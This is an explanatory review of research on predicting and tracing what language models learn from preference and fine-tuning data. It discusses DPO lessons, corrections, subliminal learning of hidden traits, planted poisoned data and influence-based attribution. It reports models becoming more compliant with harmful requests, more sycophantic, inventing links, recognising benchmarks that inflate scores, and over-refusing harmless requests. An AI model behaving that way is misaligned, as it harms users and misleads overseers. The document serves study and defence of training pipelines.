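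If the average score for cautious language were 0.30 among pairs about medicines and 0.10 in the rest of the dataset, Δ would be 0.20. The 0.10 might have nothing to do with caution. For example, if chosen responses are generally longer, many features may be more likely to appear in them. Without the subtraction, a topic that scored 0.10 would seem to reward caution even though it was no different from the rest of the data.

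The subtraction can also hide an effect that is common to every topic. If the score were 0.30 for every topic, Δ would be zero everywhere, yet DPO would probably make the model more cautious on all of them. An auditor should also look at the averages before subtraction.

There are about 417,000 combinations of topic and feature group, so the researchers use a split-half check to guard against chance. They calculate each difference separately on the odd and even rows, keep it only if the two values have the same sign, and rank the remaining differences by the smaller value. The sign check is weak alone because half of all chance differences would pass it, but the ranking favours effects that are large in both halves. They acknowledge that shared topics and templates may make their statistical tests look stronger than they are.

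This feature-conditioned view starts from a concept in the responses, while the prompt-conditioned view starts from a concept in the prompt. For the prompt-conditioned view, the researchers group features that are active on the same prompts, take the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly, and compare the chosen-minus-rejected differences in those pairs with the differences in all other pairs. This can separate lessons that an overall average would mix together. For example, rewarding refusals of requests for weapons may teach the model a useful safeguard, while rewarding refusals of ordinary requests for advice teaches it to refuse too much.

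### What an R² of 0.9 covers

To test the predictions, the team took prompts from Dolci, sampled new responses from the model before and after DPO, and measured how much each feature group had changed. They report the agreement as R², the share of the variation in the observed changes that a straight line based on the predictions accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

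Suppose four feature groups change by 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. If the squared distances from the line add up to 2, R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

The feature-conditioned view reached an R² of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95), and the prompt-conditioned view reached 0.58 (about 0.76). Bhalla and colleagues expected the prompt-conditioned view to score lower, because a prompt group often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, and may barely affect the model.

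Goodfire describes the 0.9 as agreement with "what the model actually learns", which is too broad because the prompts came from the training dataset. The model wrote new responses to them, so the result shows that its habits changed as predicted on prompts of this kind. But a model might learn a habit for Dolci's style of prompt and not show it elsewhere, and real users ask about a different mix of topics. A stronger test would hold back some of Dolci's prompts before training, add prompts from an unrelated source such as chat logs, and calculate R² separately for each set.

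The prediction and the outcome are also both measured with SAE features, so if DPO changes something that the SAE has no feature for, the change is missing from both and doesn't lower R². An R² of 0.9 is also hard to judge because the researchers don't compare it with the result from a simpler predictor. DPO trains directly on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so counting the words and formatting marks in each might predict many of the same changes. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what training will teach, whereas its own method measures this directly, but the announcement gives no comparison to support the claim.

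### Surprises in Dolci

Some of the evidence comes from prompts outside Dolci. In the feature-conditioned view, the researchers found topics in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Some of these requests used a fictional setting as cover. One asked the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer in an imaginary world. This suggested that DPO would weaken the model's refusals, and it did on standard safety benchmarks, where harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.7% after SFT to 21.7% after DPO. The share of harmless requests it answered also rose, from 88.8% to 98.8%, so DPO seems to have made the model more compliant in general.

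Developers already test for harmful compliance, as Ai2 (2026) notes in its account of the work (which is not an independent replication), so a prediction is more valuable when it concerns something nobody would have tested. Bhalla and colleagues used the prompt-conditioned view to find several such behaviours, and wrote 100 test prompts for each. When asked for resources about sensitive topics, the model invented 11 times as many web links after DPO as before. It became better at naming the benchmark a description came from, which could make its benchmark scores less trustworthy. It also wrote more enthusiastically in a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

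The physics result shows why overall scores can miss a narrow change. DPO hardly altered the model's sycophancy on a general set of tests, where it was already high after SFT. But Dolci contains a cluster of confused or speculative physics questions whose chosen responses praise the person asking. On physics prompts full of nonsense equations, the trained model's average score for praising the user rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7.

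These cases are good evidence that the method can find behaviours worth testing, but weaker evidence of how often its predictions are right, because the researchers present them as some of their most interesting results and don't report how many highly ranked predictions failed. A developer can also use the dataset diffing method from the previous section to compare a model's answers before and after a short trial of DPO. This measures actual changes, but it needs a training run and doesn't identify the relevant preference pairs.

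### Four ways to change the lesson

Once a developer has found an unwanted lesson, the next step is to stop the model from learning it without losing the rest of the data's benefit. Bhalla and colleagues treat four existing techniques as versions of the same idea. If r is the reward that a response y earns on a prompt x, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model has

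new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(r / β)

If β is 0.5 and one response earns 1.0 more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e², or about 7.4. If 0.6 of that difference comes from helpfulness and 0.4 from emojis, removing the emoji part leaves a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. The model still learns to prefer the helpful response, but the emojis no longer add to that preference. Splitting the reward this way assumes that the concepts are independent, which causes problems later.

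Data filtering removes the pairs, or only the words, from which the model would learn an unwanted behavior. It is the simplest correction and doesn't alter the training method, but it can only keep the model from learning that behavior, not train it to do the opposite.

Reward shaping keeps the data and changes how strongly each pair affects the model. Let Δ_θ measure how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than of the rejected one. With s⁺ and s⁻ as scores for the unwanted trait in the two responses, the loss for a pair becomes

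−log σ(β Δ_θ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

At the start of training, Δ_θ is zero, so without shaping the pair pushes on the model with strength 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If the chosen response contains much more of the trait, so that the added term is 2, the strength falls to 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12. Reversing the sign of λ makes the added term −2 and raises the strength to about 0.88, so the same method can also amplify a trait.

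Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training. This makes the trait more likely, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Once the developer stops steering after training, the trait should be weaker than it would have been without steering.

Inoculation prompting has the same aim but uses a written instruction. The developer adds an instruction such as "Use emoji liberally throughout your response" to the training prompts whose responses contain emojis, and leaves it out when people use the model. The model can then learn to use emojis when asked rather than as a general habit.

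### Planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues altered about 5% of the training data to test the corrections on traits they had chosen. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses and replaced 13,680 preference pairs. In each new pair, the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The traits included formality, overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness, avoiding any position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. They altered the SFT data as well as the preference pairs because, when a model almost never produces a behaviour, DPO can hardly teach it without damaging other abilities.

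The planted data produced the intended traits. For example, the model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of general capability tests. All four corrections reduced the planted traits, often by a lot, but filtering individual words worked less well on broad traits such as formality, which don't depend on particular words.

This experiment shows that the corrections can work when the developer knows exactly what to remove. It is a weaker test of whether the pipeline can discover what to remove. The team built a direction for each trait from example responses that GPT-4.1-mini had written to display that trait, so they didn't have to find it in the data. Goodfire says its pipeline also identified the goblins, but a simple word count would also pick out an unusual word repeated across 5% of the data.

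### Corrections on real data

The results for refusals are encouraging. The researchers scored refusals with a direction built from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This method doesn't require an SAE. They filtered out the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored most strongly as a refusal relative to the chosen one. Each cell below gives the share of harmful responses, then the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

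| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

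The Tulu model was trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. Both corrections kept most of DPO's gains on general benchmarks.

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which led to the fewest harmful responses in all four models. However, three of the models also answered fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than after SFT. Filtering did at least as well as SFT on both measures in all four models, so it looks like the better default for a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary refusals. A smaller λ might give reward shaping a better balance between the two measures.

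The other two corrections were less dependable. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. The effect of activation steering depended on which responses were steered. The researchers first steered the chosen responses away from refusal, which should have made the model learn refusal more strongly to compensate. In the 70B model, this only reduced harmful responses from 19.7% to 17.9%. They then steered the rejected responses toward refusal, so that training would suppress refusal less, and the rate fell to 8.8%.

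For the narrower behaviours, no correction came close to restoring the model's earlier behaviour. The last column gives the best result any correction achieved for each behaviour.

| Behaviour (100 test prompts each) | SFT | DPO | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsense physics questions, 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming the hidden benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% |
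| Features of the fan-fiction genre, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The best correction undid about 15% of the increase in links and 44% of the increase in praise. Bhalla and colleagues report that only the change in links was statistically reliable.

The result for links also casts doubt on how well the method identifies causes. The researchers removed the 9,732 pairs (3.75% of the dataset) whose chosen responses contained links, but most of the invented links remained, so those pairs were probably not the main cause. The model may have learned the habit partly from other pairs, such as ones that reward answers for looking thorough. Removing the cluster of fan-fiction prompts didn't help either, and the team later found a much larger cluster of the same kind in the SFT data. A cluster can predict a behaviour without being its main cause, although Goodfire says its method gives developers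 "the specific clusters of examples responsible". To establish the cause, a developer has to remove or change the examples and train again.

Correlated concepts are another difficulty. In a separate experiment, the team tried to reduce bold text, tables, emojis, horizontal lines and em dashes one at a time. Most corrections also reduced the other formatting habits. A linear probe for bold text seemed to partly detect heavy formatting in general. Corrections based on SAE features had fewer side effects, probably because the features were narrower, but they also removed less of the target habit. Physics sycophancy is similarly hard to isolate because it combines a subject with a habit the model already shows elsewhere.

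### Starting with a named trait, or without one

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, start from a trait that someone has named, such as sycophancy. They find its direction v from the difference between average activations on responses with and without the trait. To screen a dataset, they compare its responses with those the model would itself give to the same prompts:

predicted shift = average of (a_data − a_model) · v

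Here a_data is the average activation over the dataset's responses, and a_model is the average over the model's own responses. If the dataset's responses average 1.4 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own average 0.9, the predicted shift is 0.5 toward sycophancy.

Bhalla and colleagues compare the chosen response with the rejected one, so their main method needs preference pairs. The persona method also works on SFT data, which has no rejected responses, and it accounts for what the model already does. For example, training on a dataset full of flattery may barely change a model that already flatters as much. But the auditor must list the traits in advance, and an average over the whole dataset could easily hide sycophancy that appears only in a few hundred physics questions. Bhalla and colleagues borrow the persona method's recipe for making directions, and their use of steering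 during training resembles a technique from the same work.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) uses SAEs to find readable features that distinguish the responses people prefer from the ones they reject, without needing a list of traits. These features describe what a dataset rewards, which isn't quite the same as what a model will learn from it, since the model may already behave that way. Bhalla and colleagues see testing the hypotheses in a full-scale training run as their advance over such work.

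### When the data shows no sign of the trait

All three approaches work best when an unwanted trait is visible in the responses, which is not the case in subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the filtered sequences came to prefer owls too. The effect depended largely on the teacher and student sharing the same base model, which suggests that the signal lies in how the numbers relate to particular weights rather than in a meaning that a reader could find.

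A person who reads such numbers will see nothing wrong. A description based on SAE features would probably list number formats and arithmetic. A persona direction might show a slight shift, but only if the auditor thought to build one for owls. Bhalla and colleagues discuss subliminal learning but don't test their method on it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do test a method on data of this kind. They built datasets to give a model a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, then had people and language models screen out anything that seemed related to the target. To make a prediction, they run each of the n training examples through the untrained model, take the activation h at its last token, and average these activations at each layer. They then ask the same model a question such as "What is your favorite animal?" and add the average to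 its activations a as it answers:

signature = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

new activation = a + α × signature

The number α sets the strength of the addition. The predicted preference is the share of answers that name the target. If the panda dataset's average activation leans slightly toward pandas, adding it to the model should make the model answer "panda" more often.

| Target (Qwen3-14B) | Before training | After training | Predicted |
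|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but is far too small, since nearly every answer named him after training. The prediction for New York has the wrong direction. Training on the comparison dataset, which had no planted bias, also made New York a rare answer (0.8%), so fine-tuning itself seems to have changed this answer in a way that the average activation didn't capture.

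The choice of α makes the good results less convincing. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result", without giving a rule that an auditor could apply before knowing the outcome. Their safety experiments suggest that "best" meant the highest rate. In one, training raised the share of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. An α of 1 gave 46.90%, but they reported the 52.10% given by an α of 2. If they always took the highest rate, the method could never have predicted a fall, because an α of 0 gives the untrained model's rate.

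Even so, the average activation seems to carry some information that someone reading the data would miss. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data predicted no bias for any of the four targets. The researchers also applied the logit lens to 200 examples each from the New York dataset and an ordinary one. The probability of "New York City" was about the same for both datasets near the start of the examples, but higher for the New York dataset at later tokens.

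The conditions were favourable because every training example came from the biased set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing in normal examples would make detection harder. If only 5% of the examples carried the signal, as in the goblin experiment, the signal in the average would be about a twentieth as strong. The method also doesn't yet identify individual harmful examples. On this evidence, it can sometimes detect a hidden trait, but no method described here does so reliably.

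For small datasets, a trial run is a strong alternative to prediction. Predicting the panda preference took 449 seconds on one GPU, while fine-tuning the model took 2,519 seconds, or about 42 minutes. An auditor who can spare that time can measure the preference directly and would have seen the results for Reagan and New York. But the auditor still has to ask the right question, because asking the trained model about its favourite animal wouldn't reveal its new favourite president.

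## Which training examples caused a behaviour?

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour in a trained model may want to know which training examples to remove. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to the behaviour, meaning how differently the model would behave if the example had been absent from training. The direct way to measure this is to train the model again without the example, but doing so for every pair in a dataset of 378,341 preference pairs would take 378,341 training runs.

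### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the answer with calculus. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra importance ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The best weights shift slightly. For a small ε, the shift per unit of ε is −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal, the influence of z on it is

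I(z, φ) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights, the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights, and ∇φ converts that change into a change in behaviour. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and is trained on the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 with loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so θ shifts by 3 per unit of ε. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/4, which gives a predicted fall of 0.75, to 2.25. The true mean without the 6 is 2. The estimate is off because it assumes that θ changes linearly with ε all the way to full removal. The error shrinks as the dataset grows.

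The Hessian matters because the loss curves steeply along some combinations of weights and gently along others. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the data constrains the weights tightly, so one example moves them very little. But the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Approximations such as EK-FAC build it from much smaller matrices, but still take a lot of computation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also derives the formula by assuming that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of a neural network's loss.

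### Gradient shortcuts

Later methods avoid the Hessian. One training step on example z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L(z). It therefore lowers the loss on a test example by about η∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z). If the two gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.03. TracIn adds up these effects over K checkpoints saved during training:

TracIn score = Σ ηₖ ∇L(z_test, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ), for k = 1, …, K

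TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and combines several trained models. LESS adapts the idea to instruction tuning and to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. It also compares gradients by cosine similarity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this stops long answers from dominating because of the size of their gradients.

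All these scores are estimates, so they need checking against real training runs. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, use the attribution scores to predict each new model's output, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the results. This can take hundreds of training runs, according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*) cut the number by a factor of 2 to 5 by correcting for noise between runs, but they showed this on small models such as GPT-2.

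### Matching examples to a behaviour vector

Attribution can also use activations, which are much cheaper to compute than gradients. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compare a model before and after DPO. They take a prompt to which the two versions respond differently, run both responses through the earlier version, and average the activations over each response's tokens. The behaviour vector is the average for the new response minus the average for the old one. For each preference pair, they likewise subtract the average for the rejected response from the average for the chosen one. They then rank the pairs by cosine similarity:

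score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

where b is the behaviour vector and d is the pair's vector. Suppose b is (3, 4), which has length 5. A pair with vector (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so training on it should push the model in nearly the same direction as the behaviour. A pair with vector (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and a pair with (−3, −4) scores −1, meaning that it should teach the opposite.

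The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction. On 120 such prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from close to zero to 7.63%. To build the behaviour vector, the researchers generated 8,000 requests, kept the 150 that isolated this behaviour, and averaged their vectors at layer 20. Adding the behaviour vector to the pre-DPO model's activations produced the behaviour, raising harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, and had little effect on requests without one.

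In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt requested harmful or explicit content, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. These look like labelling errors. The developers had sampled responses from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to pick the best one, and it apparently scored compliance above refusal in these cases.

### Retraining OLMo 2

To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top-ranked pairs from the dataset of 378,341 pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the chosen one, and then repeated DPO from the start. They compared their ranking with LESS, with a language-model judge that scored how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, and with random selection. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

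| Ranking method | Filter 3,000 | Filter 12,000 | Filter 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Filtering out the 30,000 pairs selected with the behaviour vector cut harmful responses by about 63%, and switching those pairs cut them by 78%. The filtering result is better evidence of cause, because removing 30,000 random pairs barely changed the rate. Switching also adds training in favour of refusal, which could suppress the behaviour even if the original pairs had nothing to do with it. Switching random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%, a drop about 45% as large as the one achieved with the behaviour vector. With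 12,000 pairs, the behaviour vector did worse than random selection.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. The reported error margins come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out differences between training runs. These differences may be large, since filtering random pairs gave 8.18% in one run and 6.67% in another. A developer who wants to delete as little as possible might prefer the judge, which achieved 87% of the behaviour vector's best filtering result with a tenth of the deletions. But the judge's task was easy, because "toxic" describes this behaviour fairly well. A behaviour vector should help more when nobody can write a good instruction for a judge.

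Xiao and Aranguri suggest that activation similarity holds up better than gradients when a developer changes many pairs, but the evidence is mixed. LESS, a gradient method, got much worse between 12,000 and 30,000 pairs when they filtered the pairs out, but not when they switched the labels.

Ranking the dataset took about $30 of computing with the behaviour vector, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the work, shows that the $30 doesn't include building the vector. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, from both versions of the model. A language model then had to score 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the judge scored when it ranked the whole dataset. Including this step could easily bring the total above $500, although a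 developer could probably manage with a smaller search. LESS used the same 150 requests, so its $320 leaves out the same expense.

Filtering had little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 72.9% after filtering and 72.5% without changes, and instruction-following scores also held up. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, which may be noise. Switching 30,000 pairs lowered maths accuracy to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 11.2%. Random switching did about the same damage, so the damage seems to come from switching labels in general. Filtering is the safer choice unless switching's extra reduction in harm is worth these losses.

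The ranking can also help find a bad source of data. Xiao and Aranguri looked for language models whose responses appeared unusually often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair that involved any of the worst four. When they used a variant of the ranking that compares each pair to all 150 vectors separately, this cut harmful responses by 85%, to 1.17%. It also removed at least a quarter of the dataset, and they don't compare the result with dropping four models at random.

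The researchers also tried to find behaviours without naming them first, by clustering prompts and preference pairs with similar vectors. The clusters showed that DPO had taught the model to use more bold text, greet users at greater length, and comply with more harmful requests. In the newer Olmo 3, the same method pointed to harmful role-play, and a follow-up test found that harmful responses to such prompts rose from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO. The paper presents the formatting-instruction behaviour as a discovery of this method. However, Goodfire's version explains that the researchers first noticed it in a collection of user prompts with an unusual format, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

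The retraining test covers one behaviour in one family of models, because few developers release the data and checkpoints it requires. The behaviour vector depends on how the trained model responds, so the ranking needs the trained checkpoint and can only explain a behaviour after training, unlike the predictions in the previous section.

### Attributing a concept

Influence functions usually start from one test output, which can favour examples that share its wording over examples that share its meaning. Kowal and colleagues address this by replacing the output with a concept direction v, such as a probe's weights or an SAE feature. If a(x) is the activation on test input x, the concept's strength is v · a(x), and the influence of training example z on it is

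I_v(z) = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, a high score means the example strengthens the concept. The calculation takes as long as computing an ordinary influence function because it needs the same Hessian and gradients.

They then argue that cheap probe methods are first-order approximations of this score. The argument has three steps. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves a dot product of two gradients, with a minus sign in front. By the chain rule, that product equals v · M g, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, and M is a matrix that links changes on the test input to changes on the training input. Replacing M with the identity too leaves −v · g. The last step treats −g, the direction that lowers the loss, as proportional to the gap from the activation on the model's own response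 to the activation on the training response, which gives

projection difference = v · (a_data − a_model)

Chen and colleagues used this score to screen datasets with persona vectors. Dropping a_model gives the vector filter, v · a_data, which takes even less compute. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and both the training response and the model's own response have the activation (3, 2). The projection difference is 0, as it should be for an example that teaches the model nothing new, but the vector filter gives 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4.

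The derivation explains why the shortcuts might work, but it doesn't limit how wrong they can be. Replacing M with the identity makes the drastic assumption that training on one input moves the activations on every other input in the same way. In the paper's tests, the shortcuts correlated better with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions, but activation similarity is generally a poor stand-in for gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found weak agreement between methods that use different kinds of information. It didn't retrain any models to see which rankings were right.

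Kowal and colleagues did retrain, using four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The datasets covered biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong maths answers, and half of each was harmless. When the team filtered out the top-ranked examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets at reducing an "evil" score from a language-model judge. For sycophancy, the projection difference did best on two of them. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where wrong answers don't resemble malice.

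| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two leave out the work of computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

The vector filter, which needed the least compute, did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by people. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This is a weak test of attribution because there was very little harm to remove.

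### Attributing a rule for refusing

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a simple rule with many features as the target. They record 75 SAE features of Llama 3.2 3B on thousands of prompts and fit a regression that predicts how likely the model is to begin with a standard refusal. With X for the features, Y for the log-probabilities of refusal, and λ for a penalty on large weights, the regression weights are

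W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

They then take one training step on a single SFT example and estimate how W changes. W can change because the features respond differently to the prompts, or because the model becomes more likely to refuse prompts whose features stay the same. In one case, training the model to refuse a request for a violent story also strengthened the link between refusal and features for religious and ethnic groups. Developers could use this method to find training examples that teach something unintended.

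However, the rule describes the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The retraining result is also tentative. After people removed examples the method had flagged, accuracy at refusing only harmful prompts was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% for training on all 200 examples. The difference is 9 prompts out of 200, based on one training run each, and there was no control that removed random examples. The model scored 85.0% before this training, although it refused far fewer of the harmful prompts.

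### Look-alikes

Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM to compare attribution methods on practical tasks. For one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each method had to rank the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe responses to unsafe prompts, such as refusals. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.01. The attribution methods in this table used Llama 3.1 8B.

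| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Representation similarity ranks examples by how close their activations are to those of known unsafe examples. The ranking was almost perfect without the look-alikes but got worse with them, so it was probably detecting the subject of the conversation more than the harm. Gradient-based ranking had the same problem. A classifier is the better tool for harms that existing classifiers cover.

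Preference pairs may avoid part of this problem, because subtracting one response's activation from the other's cancels what they share. Suppose the first number of an activation encodes the topic and the second encodes compliance. A harmful answer at (5, 1) and a refusal at (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The pair's vector, chosen minus rejected, is (0, 2) if the harmful answer is chosen and (0, −2) if the refusal is chosen, and these point in opposite directions. In the OLMo 2 ranking, the pairs at the bottom had similar requests to those at the top, but with the refusal chosen. DATE-LM doesn't test preference pairs, so its results don't transfer directly to this method.

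The results on other tasks were also mixed. To test whether the methods could trace facts to their sources, Jiao and colleagues replaced some names with false ones so that word matching wouldn't be enough. They report that attribution beat the simpler baselines, but on the 8B model, gradient similarity and representation similarity found almost the same share of the sources in their top 50 (62.6% and 62.5%). When choosing data for fine-tuning, LESS did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests and used 11 times as much computation.

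### When similarity doesn't mean cause

An example can resemble a behaviour without having caused it. The model may already have behaved that way, as in the projection-difference example, or the two may share only a topic. In a related case, Bhalla and colleagues removed the pairs whose chosen responses contained links, but the model still invented most of its links.

Training examples can also cause behaviour they don't resemble. Wrong maths answers can make a model more malicious, and number sequences can pass on a preference for owls. Similarity in activation space is therefore most reliable when the training examples openly show the behaviour, as the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2 did.

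Averaging attribution scores over a whole document can also hide a cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution on models trained on invented facts, for which the true sources are known. The evidence for a fact is usually in a small part of a document, so averaging dilutes it. Averaging could also weaken a behaviour vector's match with a long response that shows the behaviour in only one sentence.

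*STRIDE* (2026) tries to use activations, which take little computing, without relying on resemblance. It measures how different subsets of the training data shift a model's activations, then works out which examples explain the shifts, assuming that only a few matter for any one output. It reports being more accurate than earlier methods with about a tenth of the computing, but this needs independent testing.

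Even exact retraining can miss the influence of redundant examples. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each has a measured influence of about zero. Yet the model would never have learned the fact without them. To detect their influence, a developer has to remove the whole group and retrain, and the result then applies to the group. For example, filtering 30,000 pairs from OLMo 2's data showed that the set contained causes of the behaviour, but not which pairs they were.

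## How are biased associations found and removed in a trained model?

Knowing which training examples caused a bias helps only someone who can retrain the model. An auditor who has only the trained model must find the bias in the model itself, and can try to remove it by editing activations.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early success with an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision. For some horse pictures, the heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. The classifier could no longer recognise these horses once the researchers cut out the tag, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the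 prediction from "car" to "horse". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that linked religions or nationalities to negative concepts.

Since then, researchers have learned to remove some associations like these without retraining the whole model. They have had less success showing that a biased representation leads to unfair treatment, or finding a bias nobody suspected.

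### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested removal in a deliberately extreme case. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so a classifier could score 100% without learning anything about the work. More training on the same data can't correct this, because it contains no female professors or male nurses. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

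Their method, SHIFT, has a person supply the missing information. It starts with a linear classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. The researchers use a form of attribution patching to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy. They keep only the features with a large effect, which number 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. A person then looks at the passages that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. For example, a feature that promotes female-associated words in women's biographies is irrelevant. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model processes a biography. Optionally, they then retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still set to zero.

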